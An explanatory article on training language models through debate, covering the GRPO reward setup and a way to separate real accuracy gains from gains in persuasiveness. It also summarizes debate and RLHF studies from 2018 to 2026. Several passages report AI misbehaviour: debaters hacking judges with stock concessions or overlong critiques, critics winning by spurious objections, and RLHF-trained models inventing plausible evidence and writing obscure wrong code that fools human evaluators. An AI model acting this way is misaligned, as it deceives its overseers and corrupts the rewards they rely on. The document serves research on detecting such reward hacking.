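# Does reinforcement learning on debate games make a model's proposed answers more accurate, and how can the gain be measured?

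## How debate is used to train a language model

Debate training is a method of improving a language model by having two copies of it argue. One copy, the proposer, answers a question, and the other, the critic, attacks the answer. A judge, usually a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. That verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of from examples to copy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided.

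A proposer that learns to win such arguments may be giving correct answers more often. It may also be giving answers that are harder to reject, whether or not they are correct. Either change raises its win rate, the share of proposals the judge accepts. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure proposal accuracy, the share of the proposer's first answers that match an answer key never used in training.

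### Learning from scores

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it will usually give ten different answers if asked the same question ten times. Reinforcement learning uses this variation to train the model without requiring anyone to write an example solution. The trainer samples several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the higher-scored answers become more probable.

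A raw score is awkward to learn from, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used remedy, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with other answers to the same question:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the two correct attempts and less likely to produce the text of the other two. Some versions skip the division.

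Only differences between answers in the same group provide a training signal. When the answers are all alike, the advantages vanish and learning stalls, as *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out. A debate judge that rejects most correct answers can therefore still train the proposer in the right direction, provided it rejects wrong answers to the same question even more often. But a judge with a good overall record can reinforce a wrong answer on any question where it reads better than the correct one.

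### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The model trains by self-play, taking both sides of the debate, as the programs that mastered Go did with their game.

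The judge in this game does not need to be able to answer the question alone. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the disputed point on which one side runs out of replies, without ranking every possible destination.

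Their more exact example is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it, and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a billion this takes about thirty steps, and the judge only has to do addition and check whether that one number is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge with modest computing power who inspects single answers can handle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. If the same judge watches perfectly played debates, the range of problems grows to PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which covers whatever a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call these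 results analogies, since real models do not play perfectly.

Training by debate relies on a claim from Irving et al. (2018): "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own, and that self-play can find such a pair or come close. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later formalized this reasoning. One player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other player's is one minus that probability. Where a suitable set of rules exists for a class of problems, the side arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time.

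Irving and colleagues say that whether a lie is harder to defend than the truth is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon asked whether lies are still harder to defend when the facts are not easily checked, or when the debaters are better at persuading than the judge is at resisting persuasion.

### Where the argument can fail

The most direct threat is a judge with systematic errors. Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to average out over thousands of samples. But if the judge consistently favors long answers or a confident tone, reinforcement learning rewards those traits and makes them more frequent. This is called judge hacking, and both the proposer and the critic can do it. Irving and colleagues worried about a human version, belief bias, in which a judge accepts an argument because its conclusion is already familiar.

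*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how much wrong verdicts can harm learning when debaters never see the true answers and learn from verdicts alone. It constructs problems that a learner can master after *d* mistakes when every verdict is sound, but on which *k* corrupted verdicts force at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* bad labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show how fragile a typical training run is.

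Even with a capable critic and a fair judge, a debater can also easily produce a false argument whose flaw the opponent cannot easily find. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates when such a flaw is hard to find. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites in support. Her opponent, Bob, then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking a single paper at random from those she cites. Now suppose she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. The paper's protocol therefore lets Bob win outright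 if he shows that Alice's case depends on too many small pieces. The training experiments on mathematics have no such rule, and their critic has to find the bad step and explain it to the judge in a short text.

Training may also never get near the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to refute lies because neither tells any, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Lechner and colleagues make the more basic point that a winning strategy can exist without any learner finding it. They give examples of problems on which opposed debaters cannot learn at all, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Whether a trained proposer is right more often therefore has to be tested by experiment, because the proofs only cover perfect play.

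### One round on a maths problem

Recent experiments mostly use a simpler game than the 2018 one, with only one proposed answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes a clear version. The proposer, Alice, reasons in private and then writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. The critic, Bob, sees the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads the question, solution and critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge is sampled eight times, and the proposer's reward, *r*, is the fraction of votes in its favour. The critic receives 1 − *r*. One model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts and learns from both roles, while the judge stays fixed.

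In an invented example, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. The proposer adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answers 70. The critic replies that this counts the ten multiples of 10 twice, so the total is 60. Six of the judge's eight votes go against the proposal, so the proposer scores 0.25 and the critic 0.75. Three more attempts at the question, each with its own critique, might complete the group as follows.

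| Proposer's answer | Votes to accept | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Proposer's reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.375 |
| 60 (correct) | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 70 (wrong) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70 (wrong) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.375 |

The update makes solutions that reach 60 more likely without using an answer key. It also trains the critic, whose incentive is worse. When the proposed answer is 60, which is correct, the critic can earn more only by getting the judge to reject it, perhaps by complaining that "from 1 to 100" is ambiguous. To train the critic, Kenton and colleagues hold one proposal fixed and sample several critiques of it, so a critique scores well by beating the others. In a longer variant, the proposer also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes, and the rebuttal earns the same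 reward as the solution.

In one transcript from training, the game went as intended. The task was to find the minimum of a product of two sums of ratios. The proposer's solution relied on a cubic equation having three positive roots, but the critic pointed out in a few sentences that the equation has only one real root at the value the proposer picked. The judge correctly ruled against the proposal.

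### Chosen and assigned answers

In that round, the proposer could give any answer. Many debate experiments instead assign each debater an answer to defend. Irving and colleagues did this in their own small test on images of handwritten digits, fixing in advance which player was honest and which was the liar. According to Kenton and colleagues, the training experiments of 2023 and 2024 used questions with two options and assigned a debater the wrong answer half the time.

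Assigning each debater an answer guarantees a real disagreement, which is convenient for testing whether a judge can pick the truth from two opposed cases. But it also prevents training from changing the accuracy of the proposed answers. If the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half of the time, half of the opening positions are wrong both before and after training. Training can still change how well the debaters argue and how often the judge sides with the truth. Proposal accuracy can rise only if the proposer picks its own answer and can learn that a correct one is easier to defend.

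The 2018 design let both debaters choose their answers freely, and Irving and colleagues defended it by arguing that no one in the game is forced to lie. In the game of proposal and critique, only the proposer has that freedom. The critic is rewarded only when the proposal is rejected, so it has no honest way to win when the proposal is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say that a lying critic doesn't mean the protocol has failed, because they care only about the proposer's first turn.

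### Why the first answer is what counts

Their reason is that once training ends, the developer keeps the proposer's first response and discards the critique, the rebuttal and the judge. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues also note that at test time the agents can stop once they have stated their answers. The purpose of the debate is to produce a better reward during training.

Debate training differs from debate at answering time, in which several models argue over each new question and a judge or a vote decides the answer. The arguments have to be good every time because the final answer depends on them, and the user pays for the extra text on every question. Evidence that such a debate helps a judge choose well is relevant to training, because better verdicts should produce better rewards, but it does not show that a model trained on those rewards will answer more accurately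 on its own.

### Two arms for comparison

A model's proposed answers can become more accurate during debate training for reasons unrelated to debate, because almost any sensible reward may improve a model that has room to improve. Experimenters therefore train the same starting model in two other ways for comparison.

In judge-only training, the proposer answers, the judge reads the solution without a critic, and the judge's verdict is the reward. Some papers call this arm RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), and others call it consultancy. Kenton and colleagues keep the judge's task nearly the same in both arms. Even in the judge-only arm, they tell the judge that Bob, who is absent, wins if Alice is wrong. In the counting example, a judge without a critic might overlook the double counting and accept 70 as readily as 60. The two answers would then earn about the same reward,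 and the proposer would learn nothing about which is right. If the critic helps, the debate arm should outperform this one.

Answer-key training uses no judge. In *Euston* (2026), a project on making a model less ready to agree with false mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. The program calls no other model, so flattery cannot raise the reward. Researchers usually call this method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and treat its result as an approximate upper limit on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve. The limit is approximate partly because the program checks only the final answer, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning earns full reward.

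Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has an answer key would train on it and skip the debate. They chose mathematics because they could withhold the key from the debate and judge-only arms and still use it to evaluate all three arms. They want to use the method on tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents.

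## Telling more correct answers from more persuasive ones

An experimenter with the answer key can sort the proposals into correct and wrong ones and count how many of each the judge accepted. Three rates describe the result:

- *a*, the proposal accuracy, is the share of proposals that are correct.
- *T* is the share of correct proposals that the judge accepts.
- *F* is the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts, which statisticians call the false positive rate.

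The win rate *R* follows from them, because every accepted proposal is either correct or wrong:

*R* = *a* × *T* + (1 − *a*) × *F*

In the counting example, two of the four attempts were correct, so *a* is 0.5. The judge's vote shares give a *T* of 0.81, an *F* of 0.19 and a win rate of 0.5.

Proposers with very different accuracy can have the same win rate. A proposer that is right 80% of the time wins 80% of its rounds if the judge makes no mistakes. A proposer that is right only half the time also wins 80% if the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

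### Splitting a rise in win rate

If the win rate goes up during training, the three rates are enough to work out how much of the rise came from better answers. The calculation below follows from the definitions above and does not come from a paper.

Suppose a rectangle's width and height both change. Its area then changes by the average height times the change in width, plus the average width times the change in height. (The average here is halfway between the old value and the new one, and the rule is exact.) The win rate is the sum of two such areas, and the rule applies to each:

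change in (*a* × *T*) = mean *T* × change in *a* + mean *a* × change in *T*

change in ((1 − *a*) × *F*) = −mean *F* × change in *a* + (1 − mean *a*) × change in *F*

The minus sign is there because the share of wrong answers shrinks as *a* grows. Adding the two lines gives the split:

change in *R* = (mean *T* − mean *F*) × change in *a* + mean *a* × change in *T* + (1 − mean *a*) × change in *F*

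Only the part with the change in *a* comes from accuracy. The rest comes from the judge now accepting a different share of the correct answers, the wrong answers, or both.

Here is an invented training run in which accuracy barely moves.

| | Before | After | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal accuracy, *a* | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | +0.02 |
| Acceptance of correct proposals, *T* | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
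| Acceptance of wrong proposals, *F* | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 | +0.35 |
| Win rate, *R* | 0.715 | 0.894 | | +0.179 |

Higher accuracy accounts for (0.90 − 0.575) × 0.02 = 0.0065 of the rise in win rate. More frequent acceptance of correct answers adds 0.71 × 0.10 = 0.071, and more frequent acceptance of wrong answers adds 0.29 × 0.35 = 0.1015, for a total of 0.179. A developer who tracked only the win rate would see it rise from 72% to 89%, but less than a twentieth of that rise would come from the proposer being right more often.

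The averages matter because the value of an extra correct answer changes during the run. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises the chance of acceptance by 0.45 with the judge as it was at the start, but by only 0.20 at the end. The accuracy gain therefore accounts for 0.009 of the change in acceptance rate at the starting rates and 0.004 at the final rates. The split uses the midpoint of these two values and leaves no remainder.

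Accuracy can rise a lot even when the accuracy contribution is small. If the judge accepts 70% of all proposals whether or not they are correct, a proposer could go from 50% right to 80% right without changing its win rate. The split shows what the win rate consists of, so the change in *a* is still the direct measure of whether the proposals improved. Experimenters who have all three training arms often rescale that change as the gap recovered, which is the debate arm's lead over judge-only training divided by the answer-key arm's lead over judge-only training.

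### Other reasons for acceptance to change

A rise in *T* may be a good thing. When a proposer sets out its steps in order, a correct solution is easier to check, and the judge has better grounds for accepting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a related method, the prover-verifier game, which deliberately trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate, with the aim of making its reasoning more legible. The split cannot separate clearer writing from flattery of the judge, so someone has to read the solutions to tell them apart.

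*F* can also rise because the proposer has become more accurate, even if it is no more persuasive. Suppose a proposer gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Of those errors, 200 are careless slips, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and 100 are subtle, which it accepts 70% of the time. The judge accepts 110 of the 300 wrong answers, so *F* is 0.37. Training then removes 150 of the slips and changes nothing else. The judge now accepts 80 of the remaining 150 wrong answers. *F* rises to 0.53 because most of the errors left are subtle. Similarly, *T* can fall if the proposer starts to solve problems whose correct solutions are hard to check.

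One remedy is to compare acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This comparison removes much of the effect, though the model may make a different mistake after training. It also leaves out questions that the model got wrong only once, so the resulting rate is not the *F* needed for the split.

The critic also affects *T* and *F*. Elasky and colleagues compared judges that heard only the proposer with judges that also heard a critic, without training either debater. In the three of their five model pairings where debate helped, the critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the rate at which judges rejected correct answers roughly unchanged. In debate training the critic also learns, so its progress can cancel the proposer's. Kenton and colleagues point out that a steady win rate in self-play may mean that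 neither side is improving or that both are. To tell which, they matched proposers from some stages of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. To attribute a change in *T* or *F* to the proposer, an experimenter should likewise test the old and new proposers against the same critic and judge.

### Scoring the judge

Many papers summarize *T* and *F* in a single score for the judge. The simplest is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the answer key:

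judge accuracy = *a* × *T* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*)

When most proposals are correct, scoring judges by accuracy favors those that hardly ever object. If 90% of proposals are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but gives the proposer nothing to learn from. A judge that accepts 85% of the correct proposals and only 20% of the wrong ones is far more useful, but it is right only 84.5% of the time.

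Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the proposal is correct and whether the judge accepts it. It equals 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. In terms of the rates above:

MCC = (*T* − *F*) × √( *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*R*(1 − *R*)) )

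They chose MCC because it takes account of all four combinations of verdict and truth, responds to hacking by either player, and is less distorted than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in MCC during training.

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, for a similar reason. A judge that hears only the proposer tends to agree with it, and plain accuracy would reward a judge for defaulting to one verdict. F1 is a score for one class at a time. For the class of correct proposals, it combines the share of accepted proposals that are correct with the share of correct proposals that the judge accepts, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. For wrong proposals, it does the same with rejections. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one:

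F1 for correct proposals = 2*aT* ÷ (*a* + *R*)

F1 for wrong proposals = 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *R*))

Both scores put the two judges in the right order.

| With 90% of proposals correct | Judge accuracy | MCC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that accepts everything | 0.90 | 0 (by convention) | 0.47 |
| Judge with *T* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.20 | 0.845 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

But these scores depend on the proposer as well as the judge. Suppose a judge always accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones. If proposal accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the judge's MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and its macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.64, while its accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.885. The MCC falls only because the proposer improved, so it would be a mistake to read the fall as hacking. The distortion is slight in the middle of the range. When proposal accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.75,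 the same judge's MCC falls only from 0.53 to 0.52.

None of the three scores distinguishes a proposer that gets its wrong answers accepted from a critic that gets correct answers rejected. Both problems lower the MCC, but they have opposite effects on the win rate. Publishing *a*, *T* and *F* separately separates the two, provided the test contains enough wrong proposals. At 95% accuracy, 200 questions yield about ten wrong proposals, so *F* is estimated from about ten verdicts.

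### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, and the critic learns to attack every proposal. The judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 30% for correct proposals and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. As a result, its accuracy drops from 0.84 to 0.43, its MCC from 0.50 to 0.23, and the proposer's win rate from 0.80 to 0.25.

A correct answer still receives more reward than a wrong one, although the difference between *T* and *F* has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.25. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers to one question, and each receives its average reward. Under the lenient judge the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, so the correct answers are 0.25 above the group's mean. Under the harsh judge they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, so the correct answers are 0.125 above it. If the trainer divides these differences by the group's standard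 deviation, as in GRPO, the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones under both judges. Accuracy can therefore keep rising even when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on competition mathematics in which this happened, with a critic that won by raising spurious objections.

The harsh judge still leaves the proposer fewer groups of answers to learn from, because real verdicts vary around these averages. If the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per answer, the proposer learns nothing from a group in which all four verdicts match. The lenient judge gives four matching verdicts in about 13% of groups, while the harsh judge rejects all four answers in about 44%. Averaging several votes per answer makes these ties less common.

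A critic can also be too harsh. *T* − *F* cannot exceed *T*, so a critic that wins nearly every round leaves almost no difference for the proposer to learn from. Kenton and colleagues came close to this in preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the judge was biased toward long texts, and the critic was soon winning on almost all questions.

*T* − *F* can also mislead as a predictor of whether a proposer will learn, because the rates average over all questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with 90% of proposals correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. The judge accepts 80% of proposals on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Over the whole test, *T* is 0.65, *F* is 0.275, and the MCC is 0.37, well above the harsh judge's 0.23. But on any single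 question, a correct answer is no more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the reward does not train the proposer to be more accurate. A more informative measurement is the difference in acceptance rate between correct and wrong answers to the same question, averaged over questions that produced both.

### Human approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that when people judge answers, their approval can diverge from correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trainer usually fits a reward model to human ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. The study has no critic, so it is closest to judge-only training.

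The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a programming benchmark. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

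For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated human evaluations of arguments about these passages, and the other came from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they first watched how people check code and found that they write two or three simple tests. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between human evaluators.

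The human evaluators took no part in the training. They judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether each output came from before or after training, and no one saw the same question twice. For the reading task, 35 people hired through a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

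| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward model, Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. They measured acceptance of wrong outputs only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so those percentages cannot be used directly in the split. But *T* − *F* lies between −1 and 1, so a 1.8-point change in accuracy can change approval by at most 1.8 points in either direction. At least 7.6 of the 9.4 points must therefore have come from changes in acceptance.

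Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds against 540. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setting, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's immediately failed the evaluators' tests, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's program passed the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

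Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less, but human approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. They explain that in the reading task the reward did not depend on the explanations, so these stayed unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, which did not count as approval. This is direct evidence that *T* depends on the writing.

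### What later work has added

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training setup. They corrected the setup for the reading experiment with the general reward model and did not find the effect. The original code had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, nearly nine in ten questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model had not been shown the stories at all. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and added a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased.

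That re-run covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Cutting the stories again while keeping the re-run's other changes left accuracy near chance, but accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains the failure to learn better than it explains the original decline. Wen's team replied that reinforcement-learning software commonly truncates inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators without time to read it. The two sides disagree about how strongly ordinary training brings out an incentive to mislead, but neither disputes that training on human approval can create one.

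The human study is therefore good evidence that approval can rise without correctness when the reward carries little information about the truth, but weak evidence about how often that happens in well-built training. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues removes the main objection, at least for AI judges, because their judge reads the whole mathematics question and visible solution. In the judge-only arm, the reward still kept rising while proposal accuracy and the judge's MCC fell.

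## Debaters trained to defend assigned answers, 2023 to 2024

In the first experiments that trained language models to debate, in 2023 and 2024, each debater defended an assigned answer, one of two possible. This fixed the accuracy of the debaters' answers at 50%, so the experiments measured the judge's accuracy instead.

### A story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. According to Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, English teachers with test-writing experience wrote them. A checker with unlimited reading time had to reach the same answer as the writer. Five other people then had 45 seconds to skim the passage, and fewer than half could pick the right answer from four choices. The debate experiments kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

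The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debaters' speeches. Debaters can quote the story, and a program checks each quotation against the text. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, says the design imitates a future in which AI systems know more than their supervisors. The judge serves as the non-expert and someone who has read the story as the expert, and the experiment measures how far debate closes the gap between them.

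In one of Radhakrishnan's examples, the question is where a character called Dan took his companion Blote in a flying carrier. The choices are a time machine factory and a prison, and the prison is correct. The debater for the factory quotes Dan finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory, and the program confirms the quotation. The debater for the prison quotes Dan's remark, just before the carrier passes through a barred door, that this is where they "do time". The program marks that quotation as unverified because it accepts only close matches, and the instructions tell the judge not to trust unverified quotations. The program can confirm that words appear in the story, but the judge still has to work out what they mean.

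Hiding the story from judges seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes results from two earlier groups that tested debates between people on the same dataset. Short debates did not make judges more accurate when they had limited access to the story, but debate beat a single adviser when they had no access.

### Anthropic's 2023 update

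Radhakrishnan trained debaters starting from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's current model at the time. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had responded poorly to each other. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer, so the two rewards summed to zero.

Radhakrishnan also used the answer key to train the judge, which learned to predict the correct answer from the debaters' latest speeches. Training used 1,586 questions, with another 500 held out for testing. A second judge learned from the same questions without seeing any speeches.

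| Training step | Accuracy of judge with speeches | Accuracy of judge without speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge that read the speeches probably learned to weigh arguments better, since the judge without speeches did not improve. The debaters also improved, with later versions beating earlier ones more often. But each accuracy figure in the table averages over weak and strong debaters, so the rise of 4.6 points comes from training the judge. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' skill and found no strong effect. That is probably why Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, say the earlier work failed to show a significant increase.

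The project also produced an early case of judge hacking. In initial runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the correct one might seem right "at first glance", then claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge favored this formula regardless of the story's content. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem, but it required the correct answers, which would not be available for the tasks debate is meant to supervise. Radhakrishnan suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and continuing to train the debaters on a new task.

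### Persuasiveness by selection

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them. They mainly used best-of-N, in which a debater drafts several speeches for its side and a second model, which has not read the story, picks the most persuasive one. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each speech, and debates ran for three rounds.

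They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is correct half of the time. This setup is harsher than judge-only training, where the proposer can pick an answer it has reason to think correct. A naive judge sees only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
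| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50%, and a model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%. The comparison used only 47 questions, but model judges also scored higher with debate than with consultancy on a set of 400.

Khan and colleagues then built 20 debaters of varying strength and gave them chess-style ratings based on their win rates. Debaters won more often when assigned the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, so judges were more accurate when two copies of a strong debater faced each other. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues concluded that optimizing for persuasiveness can lead to more truthful models.

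Some of the correct side's advantage may come from the setup. Judge accuracy fell without quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. The models also often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which Khan and colleagues tried to reduce through their choice of wrong answers and prompts. If earlier training had discouraged the models from arguing for falsehoods, the correct side would have had an advantage that further training could remove. Best-of-N is a mild test of the judge because it only selects from speeches the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, as it did with the formula in Radhakrishnan's early runs.

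### Self-play at New York University

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. Each debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that could take in a whole story. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches, about a fifth by human debaters and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo. In each debate, both sides wrote an opening speech at the same time, and then each replied to the other.

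Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. Khan and colleagues had used a judge with the same weakness, which may explain part of the decline they saw with persuasive consultants.

For self-play, Arnesen and colleagues modified direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts. Each time the debater had to speak, they sampled two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. The reward for a speech, *r*, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better, but this version also uses the size of the difference:

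target preference for speech 1 over speech 2 = σ(7 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the judge ends with confidence 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is 0.80. If the confidences are 0.80 and 0.79, the target is 0.52, which is almost no preference. Training adjusts the model until its relative preference for the two speeches, measured against a reference copy, comes close to the target. Each of two rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

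Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so the training can teach the model how to argue for an answer but never compares a case for the correct answer with a case for the wrong one.

The debaters' win rate against other versions from the same training rose from 31% after the imitation stage to 67% at the end. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model rose by 4 percentage points. The reported p-value is below one in a million, so the gain is unlikely to come from chance variation in the test. But the test had only 433 questions, so 4 points is about 17 questions. The p-value also does not account for how much the gain might vary if the whole training were repeated.

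### Why consultancy showed no gain

Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant by the same method, rewarding it when the judge believed its assigned answer. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before self-play and about half the time afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate. They then presented the consultant's speeches to the judge in three ways to find out which features of debate were useful. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

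| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy: a case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy: a case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy: both cases together | 75% |
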